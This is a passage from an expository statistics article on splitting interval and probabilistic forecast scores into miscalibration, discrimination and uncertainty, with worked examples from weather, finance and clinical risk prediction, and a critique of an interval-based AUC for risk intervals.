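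Murphy's method needs repeated forecasts, but forecasters rarely issue the same interval twice. If an interval occurs only once, the best "recalibrated" interval is a single point at the outcome, with a score of zero. The apparent miscalibration then equals the entire score, however good the forecasts were. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) shows this with rain forecasts for Frankfurt Airport, whose mean CRPS and apparent miscalibration were both 0.75.

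Grouping similar forecasts avoids the problem, but the result then depends on how they are grouped. In 2021 Timo Dimitriadis, Tilmann Gneiting and Alexander Jordan proposed determining the groups from the data for yes-or-no events, assuming only that the probability of the event never falls as the forecast rises.

### Estimating the three terms

Allen and colleagues apply the same idea to intervals.

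1. Put the intervals in order. One interval is higher than another if neither of its ends is lower and at least one is higher. So [25, 40] is higher than [20, 30], but [20, 40] and [25, 30] are not comparable, because one lies inside the other.
2. Estimate a distribution of outcomes for each interval with isotonic distributional regression (IDR), which Alexander Henzi, Johanna Ziegel and Gneiting introduced in 2021. IDR requires that the probability of an outcome at or below any given value never rises as the intervals get higher.
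3. Take the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of each estimated distribution. These are the ends of the recalibrated interval.
4. Compute the mean interval score of the original intervals, the recalibrated intervals and a constant interval whose ends are the same two quantiles of all the outcomes. Subtract as above.

For example, five intervals, ordered from lowest to highest, might have outcomes of 12, 18, 15, 25 and 22. To estimate each case's probability of an outcome of 16 or less, IDR starts with 1 for each outcome that qualifies and 0 for the others, which gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. The rise from the second case to the third breaks the rule, so IDR averages those two and gets 1, ½, ½, 0, 0. Repeating this with every other value in place of 16 gives the first case a certain outcome of 12, the next two an even chance of 15 or 18, and the last two an even chance of 22 or 25.

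IDR has no settings to tune, and it guarantees that neither discrimination nor miscalibration is negative. Among all sets of intervals that respect the order, the recalibrated intervals from IDR have the lowest average interval score on the data. The original intervals respect the order by definition, and so does a constant interval, so neither can have a lower average score than the recalibrated intervals.

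The guarantee depends on how step 1 defines "higher". Ordering intervals by their midpoints would make every pair comparable, but it would put [15, 28] above [10, 30] even though its upper end is lower. The original forecasts could then violate the order that IDR imposes, so recalibrating them could make the score worse.

### When the estimates are reliable

Besides at least 500 cases and few nested intervals, Allen and colleagues require outcomes that roughly rise with the intervals.

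Recalibration can overfit a small sample. In the example with five cases, the recalibrated 90% intervals are [12, 12], [15, 18] twice and [22, 25] twice. They contain every outcome, and their average score of 2.4 is far better than anyone could expect on new data. Overfitting makes discrimination and miscalibration too large by the same amount. The difference between them is still correct, because it equals the constant interval's score minus the forecaster's.

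We can also check IDR's fit by computing coverage twice, counting outcomes that lie exactly on an interval endpoint first as misses and then as hits. Such outcomes occur because IDR's endpoints are observed outcomes. The nominal level always lies between the two coverage figures. A wide gap between them suggests a coarse and unreliable fit, although it can also arise when many outcomes have the same value.

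### Six simulated forecasters

Allen and colleagues tested the method on the simulation that includes the "unfocused" forecaster. Each of 1,000 outcomes is normally distributed around a level that changes from day to day, and six forecasters give 90% intervals.

| Forecaster | Distribution behind the interval | Coverage | Mean width | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | The correct one | 88% | 3.29 | 4.23 |
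| Unfocused | Equal mix of the correct one and a copy shifted one unit up or down | 89% | 3.68 | 4.56 |
| Constant | The overall distribution, every day | 91% | 4.65 | 5.92 |
| Biased | The correct one shifted one unit up or down | 73% | 3.29 | 6.55 |
| Mixed | The constant or the sign-reversed one, by coin toss | 73% | 3.95 | 10.46 |
| Sign-reversed | The correct one with the sign of the level reversed | 56% | 3.29 | 14.55 |

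The ideal and constant forecasters are both calibrated, so the 1.69 points between them are almost entirely discrimination. Coverage could never reveal this difference.

The biased forecaster scores worse than the constant one, but her forecasts contain useful information. Recalibration widens her intervals from 3.29 to 3.86, still narrower than the 4.56 of a constant interval fitted to the same data. Someone who could correct her forecasts would be right to prefer them to the constant ones.

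The sign-reversed forecaster predicts high values when the outcome will be low, so no increasing relation links her intervals to the outcomes. IDR therefore replaces all her intervals with the constant interval. Her discrimination is zero, and her miscalibration is about 14.55 − 5.92 = 8.6.

Yet she knows as much as the ideal forecaster, and anyone who noticed the mistake could fix it by reversing the signs. A recalibration that allowed any relation would give her a discrimination of about 1.7 and a miscalibration of about 10.3. Allen and colleagues accept this as a possible drawback but consider such forecasts unlikely in practice. That seems reasonable, since a forecaster would probably notice if her predictions were consistently backwards.

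### Three real datasets

The same paper compares eight ways of producing 90% intervals on three standard datasets: test results from STAR, a study of class sizes in Tennessee (433 test cases); bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. (2,178); and comments on Facebook posts (8,190). Six are versions of split conformal prediction, based on ridge regression (a form of linear regression), random forests or neural networks, and three of the six adapt the width to each case. The other two methods use neural networks that predict quantiles directly, one with a conformal correction and one without.

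Coverage was between 87% and 91% for every method on every dataset, so it hardly distinguishes the methods. The scores vary much more, as these results for the Facebook data show.

| Method | Coverage | Mean width | Mean score | Comparable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 90% | 3.72 | 12.59 | 100% |
| Random forest | 91% | 1.87 | 9.26 | 100% |
| Random forest, adaptive width | 90% | 1.62 | 7.56 | 97% |
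| Quantile network, conformal | 90% | 1.11 | 6.17 | 60% |
| Quantile network | 89% | 1.57 | 4.34 | 59% |

On the bicycle and Facebook data, the ridge methods discriminated least. The other methods discriminated about equally well, and the quantile networks scored best mainly because they were better calibrated. The adaptive random forest shows that short intervals and correct coverage don't guarantee the best score. Its narrow intervals reflected high discrimination, but its miscalibration was also high, so it scored worse than both quantile networks.

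Every method had some miscalibration, which Allen and colleagues take to suggest that none was isotonically calibrated. But even the ideal forecaster's miscalibration wasn't exactly zero in their simulation, so a small positive value is weak evidence against calibration without a significance test.

The STAR results are weaker evidence about the separate terms, because 433 cases are fewer than the recommended minimum. With adaptive ridge regression, only 51% of pairs were comparable, and coverage after recalibration was 75% or 94%, depending on whether outcomes on the endpoints count as covered. For ordinary ridge regression the figures were 87% and 91%. The adaptive version's high discrimination and high miscalibration are therefore probably both exaggerated.

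A more reliable finding is that most methods had more miscalibration than discrimination on STAR, which means they scored worse than a constant interval. This comparison doesn't depend on IDR, though it slightly favors the constant interval because that interval's ends come from the test outcomes.

Ordinary split conformal prediction gives every case the same interval width, so no interval is nested inside another and IDR can compare them all. Methods that adapt the width produce nested intervals, which IDR cannot compare, and these methods are often the ones whose calibration an analyst most wants to examine.

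### What the discrimination term measures

The discrimination term is the improvement in score from using the information in the forecasts instead of ignoring it. It has the same units as the outcome and is not the share of pairs that the forecasts rank correctly.

In the first example, every trip in heavy traffic takes at least as long as every trip in light traffic. If heavy traffic meant 50 to 60 minutes instead of 30 to 40, the order would be the same, but discrimination would rise from 9.5 to 29.5 because the constant interval would have to run from 21 to 59 minutes.

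Discrimination can also be large when the forecasts imply no order. The forecaster described earlier knows whether a day will be calm, with outcomes spread over 10 units, or turbulent, with outcomes spread over 100. If both ranges have the same centre, her intervals are nested and nobody could use them to predict which of two days will have the higher outcome. Her expected score is 18.05, while the best constant interval scores about 50.5, so her discrimination is about 32.

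Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, compare Murphy's term with the Gini index, a measure of ordering closely related to the AUC. They consider forecasts of an average, such as the expected cost of an insurance policy. They show that the Gini index in effect weights errors differently for each model, depending on that model's predictions, and that in most practical cases the two measures rank models differently. They recommend Murphy's term for choosing a model. Their argument is good if the predicted values themselves matter, as they do for insurance premiums, but weaker if the user only needs an order.

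Discrimination also doesn't show how much information the forecaster failed to use. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, add a term for information lost between a model's inputs and its prediction. For example, a model might read a patient's full medical record but assign the same risk to two patients whose records differ in important ways. This loss can occur even when the model's predictions are perfectly calibrated.

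### Full distributions and weather forecasts

Arnold and colleagues use the same procedure to split the CRPS. One distribution counts as higher than another if, for every value, it gives an equal or lower probability to outcomes at or below that value. Two normal distributions with different standard deviations never meet this requirement, because their cumulative probabilities always cross somewhere, often far out in a tail. Arnold and colleagues therefore cut off the distant tails before comparing, as long as this changes the mean CRPS by less than a thousandth.

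Intervals are easier to order than whole distributions because only their two endpoints matter. Allen and colleagues note that one could split the WIS in the same way, and that its terms would approach those for the CRPS as more intervals are added.

For the Frankfurt rain forecasts, IDR gives a miscalibration of 0.34, while three earlier methods that avoid the problem of unique forecasts give values between 0.08 and 0.18. Uncertainty is 1.21, and discrimination is 0.80 by IDR but 0.54 by the method with the lowest miscalibration. These differences are too large for terms from different methods to be comparable.

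In 2026 several groups used such splits to compare AI weather models with traditional physics-based ones. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines single-number forecasts of record heat, cold and wind in 2022 from three AI models and the European weather centre's high-resolution physics model. It scores them with a version of squared error that concentrates on values beyond the old records.

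Discrimination was similar for all four models, and most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration. The physics model predicted about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, while the AI models predicted 0.4 to 0.6 times as many. At longer lead times the physics model scored much worse, mainly because of false alarms.

That doesn't make the physics model a worse source of information about extremes. Biegert and colleagues point out that "calibrated" here means matching the average outcome, whereas the physics model produces one possible course of the weather. Their score also penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, and a user who fears missed heatwaves might weigh the errors differently.

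Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, compared rainfall forecasts for Africa after recalibrating every model with IDR, reasoning that a forecasting centre would correct a model before using it. After recalibration, the AI models' CRPS was typically about 5% better than the physics model's, though the physics model did better in dry, high areas. They fitted the corrections on separate data, which is more realistic than fitting and scoring on the same cases, but it means the miscalibration term is no longer guaranteed to be zero or above.

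Leaving out miscalibration can change which model ranks higher. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) reports that an American physics model and a version of the AI model GraphCast sometimes switched order when compared on discrimination instead of the overall score.

### Straight lines instead of steps

Isotonic estimates of miscalibration may be inaccurate. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) used isotonic regression in two ways to compute miscalibration for insurance premiums. One estimate seemed too low and the other seemed too high because of overfitting, but nobody could confirm either error without knowing the true risks.

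Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, object that isotonic regression overfits and that its behaviour in large samples is poorly understood, especially for time series. They recalibrate with a straight line instead, which is less flexible but allows them to test whether two forecasters differ in discrimination or miscalibration. In one application, professional forecasters of US inflation discriminated significantly better than consumers, although the difference in overall scores was usually not significant.

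Their other application concerns the 1% quantile of daily returns on S&P 500 futures from 2008 to 2022. Banks call this the value-at-risk, and it is also the lower end of a central 98% interval. The uncertainty term is 5.579 for every model.

| Model | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | P-value of calibration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses prices within each day | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 0.003 |
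| Standard volatility model | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 0.006 |
| Quantile of the past 250 days | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 0.321 |

The test rejects the calibration of the two models with the best scores and passes the one with the worst. The model that uses prices within each day is the most miscalibrated, but its extra discrimination outweighs this. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that banking rules based on calibration tests could therefore favour the simple 250-day method, which is slow to react when a crisis begins.

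## What do pointwise measures fail to show about ranking?

Coverage, width, the interval score and the WIS never compare one case with another. In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Li and Engelhard argued that such measures are "fundamentally local and pointwise" and so can't show how well a model ranks cases. They argued that people who predict risks with intervals therefore need a different measure.

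The October version, *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)*, makes a narrower criticism in its abstract, that the ROC curve and the AUC were designed for single-number predictions and don't capture how uncertainty affects discrimination. This is a criticism of the AUC, not of interval scores, and it is correct, because computing an ordinary AUC requires reducing each interval to one number.

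The February argument is more ambitious. Nobody disputes that the WIS averages separate scores, or that ranking depends on comparing cases. It is less clear that such an average contains no information about order, or that anyone could have used the WIS for risk intervals.

### Two forecasters with the same scores

This example shows where the argument is right. Suppose tomorrow's highest temperature will be 10 degrees in one town and 11 in another. Forecaster A predicts medians of 9 and 12, and forecaster B predicts 11 and 10. Both forecasters' 50% intervals extend half a degree on either side of the median, and their 90% intervals extend two degrees.

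| | A, first town | A, second town | B, first town | B, second town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| Median | 9 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| 50% interval | [8.5, 9.5] | [11.5, 12.5] | [10.5, 11.5] | [9.5, 10.5] |
| 90% interval | [7, 11] | [10, 14] | [9, 13] | [8, 12] |
| Width part of the WIS | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Underprediction part | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Overprediction part | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
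| WIS | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Each penalty of 0.40 is (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 × 0.5) / 2.5.

The two forecasters have the same coverage at both levels, the same widths and the same average WIS. Each part of the WIS also has the same average for both forecasters, with 0.18 for width, 0.20 for underprediction and 0.20 for overprediction. But A correctly predicts that the second town will be warmer, and B predicts the reverse.

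The CRPS and the logarithmic score would also give the forecasters the same average, as would any score that depends only on the error and the shape of the forecast. Each forecaster is 1 degree too low once and 1 degree too high once, and all their intervals have the same shape. Whether the forecasts put the towns in the right order depends on which town's forecast is too low and which is too high, but the average is the same either way.

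### The same order with much worse scores

Measures of order, by contrast, ignore how far forecasts are from the outcomes. Suppose A submits her forecasts in tenths of a degree by mistake, so that every number is ten times too large. Her medians become 90 and 120, and her 90% intervals become [70, 110] and [100, 140]. She still ranks the towns correctly, but no outcome falls inside any of her intervals, and her average WIS rises from 0.58 to 86.3.

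Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, makes the same point about order-based scores for yes-or-no events, such as the AUC. These scores are useful for comparing algorithms whose outputs aren't probabilities, but they don't measure calibration.

Byrne also shows that the AUC is not proper in general. Suppose a storm will cut power to villages 1 and 2 together (probability 1/2), village 3 alone (7/16) or village 4 alone (1/16). An honest forecaster ranks villages 1 and 2 tied for first, then village 3, then village 4. Her expected AUC is 31/48, or about 0.65.

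She can raise her expected AUC to 33/48, or about 0.69, by moving village 3 to the top, although she thinks village 3 is less likely to lose power than villages 1 and 2. If village 3 is the only one affected, the move raises the AUC from 1/3 to 1. If villages 1 and 2 are affected, it lowers the AUC from 1 to 1/2. The expected gain of 7/16 × 2/3, or about 0.29, is larger than the expected loss of 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.25.

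Byrne proves that honest ordering is best if the outcomes are independent or if the forecaster knows the number of positives in advance. The organizers of a contest on the website Kaggle met the second condition by telling competitors that exactly half of the 8,960 outcomes they had to predict were positive.

### How an average score rewards good order

Forecasters A and B tie because A's better order comes with another fault. She predicts a difference of 3 degrees between the towns when the true difference is 1. The squared errors of their medians show how the two effects cancel. For any set of forecasts,

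mean squared error = bias² + variance of forecasts + variance of outcomes − 2 × covariance.

Here the bias is the average forecast minus the average outcome, and the covariance is positive if higher forecasts tend to go with higher outcomes.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of forecasts | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance of outcomes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −2 × covariance | −1.50 | +0.50 |
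| Mean squared error | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Mean squared error is a pointwise measure, but it contains a term for how well the forecasts track the outcomes across cases. Forecaster A gains 2 points on that term and loses 2 because her forecasts are too spread out.

Changing only the order of the forecasts changes the WIS. If B swapped her two forecasts, her average WIS would fall from 0.58 to 0.18. If A swapped hers, her average would rise to 1.18. When the intervals all have the same shape, swapping two wrongly ordered forecasts never raises the average WIS, because the swap brings the two errors closer together without changing their sum. The WIS is a convex function of the error (its graph is straight or curves upwards), so this can't increase the total penalty.

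*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) gives an example of how large the reward for good order can be. Two experts each forecast the chance of rain on the same 1,000 days, and it rains on 500 of them. Both use the probabilities 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, each on 100 days. Expert 1 is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5 of the days when she says 5%, on 15 of the days when she says 15%, and so on. For expert 2, it rains on 1 of the 100 days at each probability below 50% and on 99 of the 100 days at each probability above 50%.

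| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Perfect | Poor |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.99 |

(This Brier score is twice the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome.)

Nane and Cooke consider it a problem that the badly calibrated expert gets the better score. They don't report the AUCs, but AUCs calculated from their counts show that expert 2 is much better at telling wet days from dry ones, which explains the result. The Brier score in this example is exactly 1.165 minus the AUC, so this pointwise score carries the same information as a measure of ranking. This happens because the experts use the same evenly spaced probabilities equally often, so they can differ only in which days receive which probability.

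They worry that a proper score can reward discrimination enough to outweigh bad calibration, which is almost the reverse of Li and Engelhard's objection.

The connection is looser when forecasters use different sets of probabilities, but it doesn't disappear. Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, proves that a model with a nearly perfect proper score must also rank well. For the simple Brier score, which is the squared gap without the doubling, the result is

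best possible AUC − model's AUC ≤ √(excess Brier score) / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of positives. The excess is the difference between the model's expected Brier score and that of someone who knows every patient's true risk.

A model loses AUC only on pairs of patients that it ties or orders wrongly, and each such pair lowers AUC in proportion to the gap between the two true risks. The model can tie or misorder a pair only if its errors on the two patients add up to at least that gap. The shortfall in AUC is therefore at most the average absolute error of the predicted risks, divided by p(1 − p). The average absolute error is at most the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the excess Brier score.

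The guarantee is weak unless the excess is tiny. If half the patients are positive, an excess of 0.0001 means the AUC is within 0.04 of the best possible, but an excess of 0.01 only means it is within 0.4. If only 1% of patients are positive, even an excess of 0.0001 gives a limit above 1, which rules out nothing. Agarwal's theorem also covers only yes-or-no outcomes, and in practice nobody knows the excess, because calculating it requires the true risks. The theorem does show that a pointwise score can reward ranking, but the AUC still needs to be checked even when the Brier score is good.

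### Recovering the order from the same data

The forecasts and outcomes can distinguish A from B even though the average WIS can't. Suppose the same pair of forecasts and outcomes recurs on 500 days. The isotonic decomposition compares the forecasts with a constant interval and with a recalibrated version that preserves their order. For the 90% intervals, it gives these results.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
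| Uncertainty | 1 | 1 |
| Discrimination | 1 | 0 |
| Miscalibration | 4 | 3 |
| Mean interval score | 4 | 4 |

The constant interval is [10, 11], with a score of 1. A's lower interval always precedes an outcome of 10 and her higher one an outcome of 11, so recalibration replaces them with those exact numbers, for a score of 0. B's higher interval always precedes the lower outcome. Recalibration must preserve the order of her intervals, so the best it can produce is [10, 11] every time. A has more discrimination than B but also more miscalibration by the same amount, so their total scores are the same.

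The isotonic constraint matters because Murphy's original decomposition, which ignores order, would give A and B identical terms. B's forecasts are backwards, like those of the sign-reversed forecaster in the simulation by Allen and colleagues, so anyone who knows this can use them to identify the warmer town perfectly.

A single pair of towns would produce the same table but would be poor evidence of skill, because a forecaster who guesses has an even chance of ordering two towns correctly. Ordering many different pairs correctly is unlikely to be luck. Reports should therefore include the individual forecasts and outcomes as well as the average score, because readers can't recover the order from the average.

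### A hundred heads in a row

Cooke makes a related objection, about calibration instead of ranking. Nane and Cooke write that "equal scores do not imply equal quality." Suppose an expert gives a 50% probability of heads for each of 100 coin tosses. Under the standard proper scores, she earns the same score for heads as for tails, so her total is the same if the coin lands heads 100 times as it is if the coin lands heads 50 times.

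The arithmetic is right, and measuring ranking wouldn't help. All her forecasts are equal, so her AUC is 0.5 for any mixture of heads and tails, and undefined if every toss is heads. But there are several ways to detect the difference.

One is to compare her with another forecaster, say one who gives heads a 90% probability every time. The table shows the average squared penalties.

| | After 100 heads | After 50 heads and 50 tails |
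|---|---|---|
| Expert who says 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rival who says 90% | 0.01 | 0.41 |

The expert's score is the same in both cases, but she loses badly in the first and wins in the second. Proper scores are mainly for comparing forecasters on the same events, and they do that correctly here.

An analyst can also distinguish the two cases by splitting the score into miscalibration and uncertainty. If all 100 flips land heads, the best constant forecast is 100%, which has no penalty, so the expert's whole score of 0.25 is miscalibration. If 50 land heads, the best constant forecast is 50%, so her whole score is uncertainty. The analyst could also count the heads, since the chance of 100 in a row from a fair coin is about one in 10³⁰.

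Cooke prefers to evaluate an expert's forecasts as a set. His Classical Model is a method for weighting and combining experts' judgments. Each expert gives the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of several quantities whose true values the analyst knows or will learn. If an expert is right about her uncertainty, 5% of the true values should fall below her lowest quantile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above her highest quantile. The analyst calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a departure from these shares at least as large as the one observed.

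For example, suppose all ten true values lie above an expert's medians, and only one lies above her 95% quantile. The test gives a probability of about 0.003, although the usual approximation is rough for so few questions. An expert with true values split evenly above and below her medians would get a much higher probability.

Nane and Cooke (2023), in *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores*, try to build such a test from the scores themselves. They first convert each true value into v, the probability that the expert gave to a value at least that low. If her forecasts are right, v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The CRPS on this scale is

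1/3 − v + v²,

which runs from 1/12 when the true value is at her median to 1/3 when it is at either extreme, with an expected value of 1/6. They work out the exact distribution of the total over several independent questions, so an analyst can tell whether an expert's total is suspiciously high.

However, this score is the same for v and 1 − v. If the true values all fall above an expert's medians, she can have the same total as an expert whose true values fall evenly above and below the medians. This is the coin-toss problem again, with "above the median" in place of "heads". Nane and Cooke acknowledge that their test is insensitive to this bias. The three parts of the WIS would reveal it, because all the penalties would count as underprediction.

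### Risk intervals have no outcome to score against

The February argument has a more basic problem than its account of averages. Its case for a risk-interval measure rests on a criticism of the WIS, which applies to intervals for outcomes. Analysts cannot compute the WIS for risk intervals because it requires the observed value of the quantity the interval is meant to contain, and nobody observes a patient's risk.

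The analyst could try using the patient's outcome, coded as 0 or 1, instead of the unknown risk. Suppose a model gives a patient a 90% risk interval of [0.25, 0.35], and her true risk is 0.30. The interval contains her true risk, but it can never contain her outcome.

| | Interval score if she stays healthy | Interval score if she falls ill | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.35] | 0.1 + 20 × 0.25 = 5.1 | 0.1 + 20 × 0.65 = 13.1 | 7.5 |
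| [0, 1] | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For every patient whose true risk is between 5% and 95%, the useless interval [0, 1] has a better expected score than an interval that extends five percentage points either side of the true risk. A model that gave everyone [0, 1] would therefore score better than one that estimated those risks almost exactly.

The interval score is designed to reward forecasters for reporting quantiles of the outcome, which here are 0 and 1. So the WIS would be the wrong measure for risk intervals even if it did compare cases.

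No other score that compares a reported range of risks with a single outcome can fully solve the problem. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) that no loss function seems to give a model the right incentive to report its uncertainty about a probability.

Suppose one doctor is certain that a patient's risk is 0.30, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.50. Both expect the patient to fall ill with probability 0.30, so any given report has the same expected penalty for both. If "exactly 0.30" were the uniquely best report for the first doctor, it would also be the best for the second, who would then do better by hiding her uncertainty. A score can avoid this by using only the average probability, but then neither doctor has any reason to report the spread honestly.

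Bengs and colleagues conclude that an evaluator would need to compare the reports with a sample of true probabilities. They also conclude that "such data cannot exist even in principle", because each patient's true risk is assumed to be a single fixed number.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, propose a way around similar impossibility results by involving the person who will use the forecast. Their example is a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%. She can't tell which report would give her the best expected score, because the answer varies across that range. The user can help by explaining how they will turn a range into a decision, for instance by averaging the possibilities or preparing for the worst.

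If the forecaster knew the exact rule, she could tailor her report to it. Singh and colleagues therefore have the user choose the rule at random and reveal only each rule's probability. They prove that a score built this way can make honest reporting of the whole range strictly best. But an honest forecaster can still be wrong, and the score doesn't show whether a particular interval contains the patient's true risk.

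An analyst who doesn't know anyone's true risk can still observe which patients fell ill and check whether their risk intervals tend to lie above those of the patients who stayed healthy.

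## How is ranking measured when each risk is given as an interval?

Li and Engelhard compare every patient who had the event (a positive) with every patient who did not (a negative), using risk intervals instead of single numbers. The positive's interval is [L₁, U₁] and the negative's is [L₀, U₀]. Each pair has one of three results.

- The pair is **confidently correct** if the positive's whole interval lies above the negative's, so that L₁ > U₀.
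- It is **confidently wrong** if the positive's whole interval lies below the negative's, so that U₁ < L₀.
- It is **undecided** if the intervals overlap.

Two numbers summarise the results:

AUC_L = share of pairs that are confidently correct

AUC_U = 1 − share of pairs that are confidently wrong.

AUC_L counts every pair with overlapping intervals as a failure and AUC_U counts every such pair as a success, so the difference between them is the share of pairs whose intervals overlap.

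Take the five patients from the stroke example again, this time with an interval around each predicted risk.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Risk interval | Stroke? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | [0.65, 0.90] | yes |
| B | 0.4 | [0.30, 0.50] | yes |
| C | 0.6 | [0.55, 0.70] | no |
| D | 0.4 | [0.20, 0.60] | no |
| E | 0.1 | [0.05, 0.20] | no |

These are the six pairs.

| Pair | Comparison | Result |
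|---|---|---|
| A and C | A starts at 0.65, below C's upper end of 0.70 | Undecided |
| A and D | 0.65 is above 0.60 | Correct |
| A and E | 0.65 is above 0.20 | Correct |
| B and C | B ends at 0.50, below C's lower end of 0.55 | Wrong |
| B and D | B's interval lies inside D's | Undecided |
| B and E | 0.30 is above 0.20 | Correct |

Three pairs are correct, one is wrong and two are undecided, so AUC_L is 3/6 = 0.50 and AUC_U is 5/6 = 0.83. The ordinary AUC, 0.75, lies between them. It always does when each predicted risk lies inside its own interval, because replacing the intervals with points can't reverse the order of a pair whose intervals don't overlap.

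### The two curves

An ordinary ROC curve shows the share of positives and the share of negatives that a model flags as the threshold falls. A risk interval can straddle the threshold, so Li and Engelhard draw two curves. The strict curve counts a positive as flagged only when its whole interval is above the threshold, but counts a negative as flagged when any part of its interval is above the threshold. The lenient curve swaps these two rules.

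The area under the strict curve is AUC_L. The curve moves one step to the right each time the falling threshold passes the upper end of a negative's interval. Its height at that step is the share of positives whose lower ends are above that point, that is, the share confidently above that negative. The steps are equally wide, so the area is the average of these heights over the negatives, or P(L₁ > U₀).

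In the example, no positive's interval starts above the upper end of C's interval, one of the two starts above D's, and both start above E's, so the area is (0 + ½ + 1)/3 = 0.50. The lenient curve moves right at the lower end of each negative's interval, and its height there is the share of positives whose upper ends are higher. The area under it, AUC_U, is (½ + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.83.

Gray and Ferson (2021) had already used bounded ROC curves in *Logistic Regression Through the Veil of Imprecise Data*, but for a different source of uncertainty, measurements known only to within a range. They fit every logistic regression consistent with the ranges and give each new case the lowest and highest probability from those fits. If this interval contains the decision threshold, the model returns what they call a "dunno".

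They illustrate this with 100 test cases, 46 of them positive. At a threshold of 0.5, their model identifies 26 of the positives, misses 10 and leaves the other 10 undecided. Its sensitivity, the share of positives it identifies, is therefore between 26/46 = 0.57 and 36/46 = 0.78. Over all thresholds, the AUC is between 0.844 and 0.956. Pairing the worst sensitivity with the worst false-alarm rate at each threshold gives Li and Engelhard's strict curve. Li and Engelhard add the interpretation of the areas as shares of pairs and the connection to the best achievable ranking.

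### Is overlap the right test?

Allen and colleagues use a looser order for recalibrating intervals, in which one interval can rank above another even if the two overlap. Under this order, patient A ranks above patient C because both ends of A's interval are higher. The example then has four correct pairs, one wrong pair and one undecided pair (B and D, whose intervals are nested).

The looser order would be a poor measure of uncertainty. If every interval had the same width, the order would rank every pair except exact ties, and the share of correctly ranked pairs would equal the ordinary AUC of the midpoints, however wide the intervals were. It would rank [0.11, 0.51] above [0.10, 0.50], although a doctor would have little reason to trust that ranking.

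On the other hand, requiring disjoint intervals is stricter than their stated confidence level suggests. Suppose two patients' estimated risks have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error, s. Their 90% intervals are disjoint only if the estimates differ by more than 3.29s. The standard error of the difference is 1.41s, so requiring disjoint 90% intervals amounts to requiring 98% confidence that the risks differ.

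The errors in two patients' estimated risks usually aren't independent either, because one model produces both estimates. Suppose one bootstrap refit gives the patients risks of 30% and 25%, and another gives them 40% and 34%. The intervals overlap, but the first patient ranks higher both times. If that holds in all 300 refits, the bootstrap shows no uncertainty about the order, yet AUC_L counts the pair as undecided.

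For each pair of patients, one could instead count how many refits rank each one higher. Cheng and Hüllermeier (2011), in *Label Ranking with Abstention*, describe an earlier method that ranks labels by the votes of many models and abstains when the vote is too close. They point out that votes can form a cycle. If three refits rank three patients as ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Disjoint intervals can't produce a cycle. But a cycle matters only when a complete ranking is needed, and counting pairs doesn't require one.

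### A limit on the best possible AUC

No ranking can have a higher expected AUC than one that orders patients by their true risks. Li and Engelhard use risk intervals to put limits on that best possible AUC.

Let α₁ be the share of positives whose intervals miss their true risk, and α₀ the corresponding share of negatives. For a random pair, the probability that at least one interval misses is

p = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₀).

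Suppose neither interval misses and the positive has the higher true risk. Then U₁ is at least the positive's true risk, which is higher than the negative's, which is at least L₀. So U₁ > L₀, and the pair can't be confidently wrong. Every pair that the best ranking gets right is therefore either not confidently wrong or has an interval that misses, which gives the upper limit. A similar argument, starting from L₁ > U₀, gives the lower one:

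AUC_L − p ≤ best possible AUC ≤ AUC_U + p.

With 10% miscoverage in each class, p = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. In Li and Engelhard's study of deaths in intensive care, a random forest has an AUC_L of 0.637 and an AUC_U of 0.925, so the limits are 0.637 − 0.19 = 0.447 and 0.925 + 0.19 = 1.115. These limits rule out no possible value, because the best possible AUC is always between 0.5 and 1.

The lower limit, AUC_L, isn't needed, because the ordinary AUC of any model gives a better lower limit on the best possible AUC. Another model in the same study has an AUC of 0.835 on test patients, so the best possible AUC is at least that, apart from sampling error. AUC_L is still a valid lower limit, whether or not the intervals contain the true risks, because ranking patients by the midpoints of their intervals gets every confidently correct pair right.

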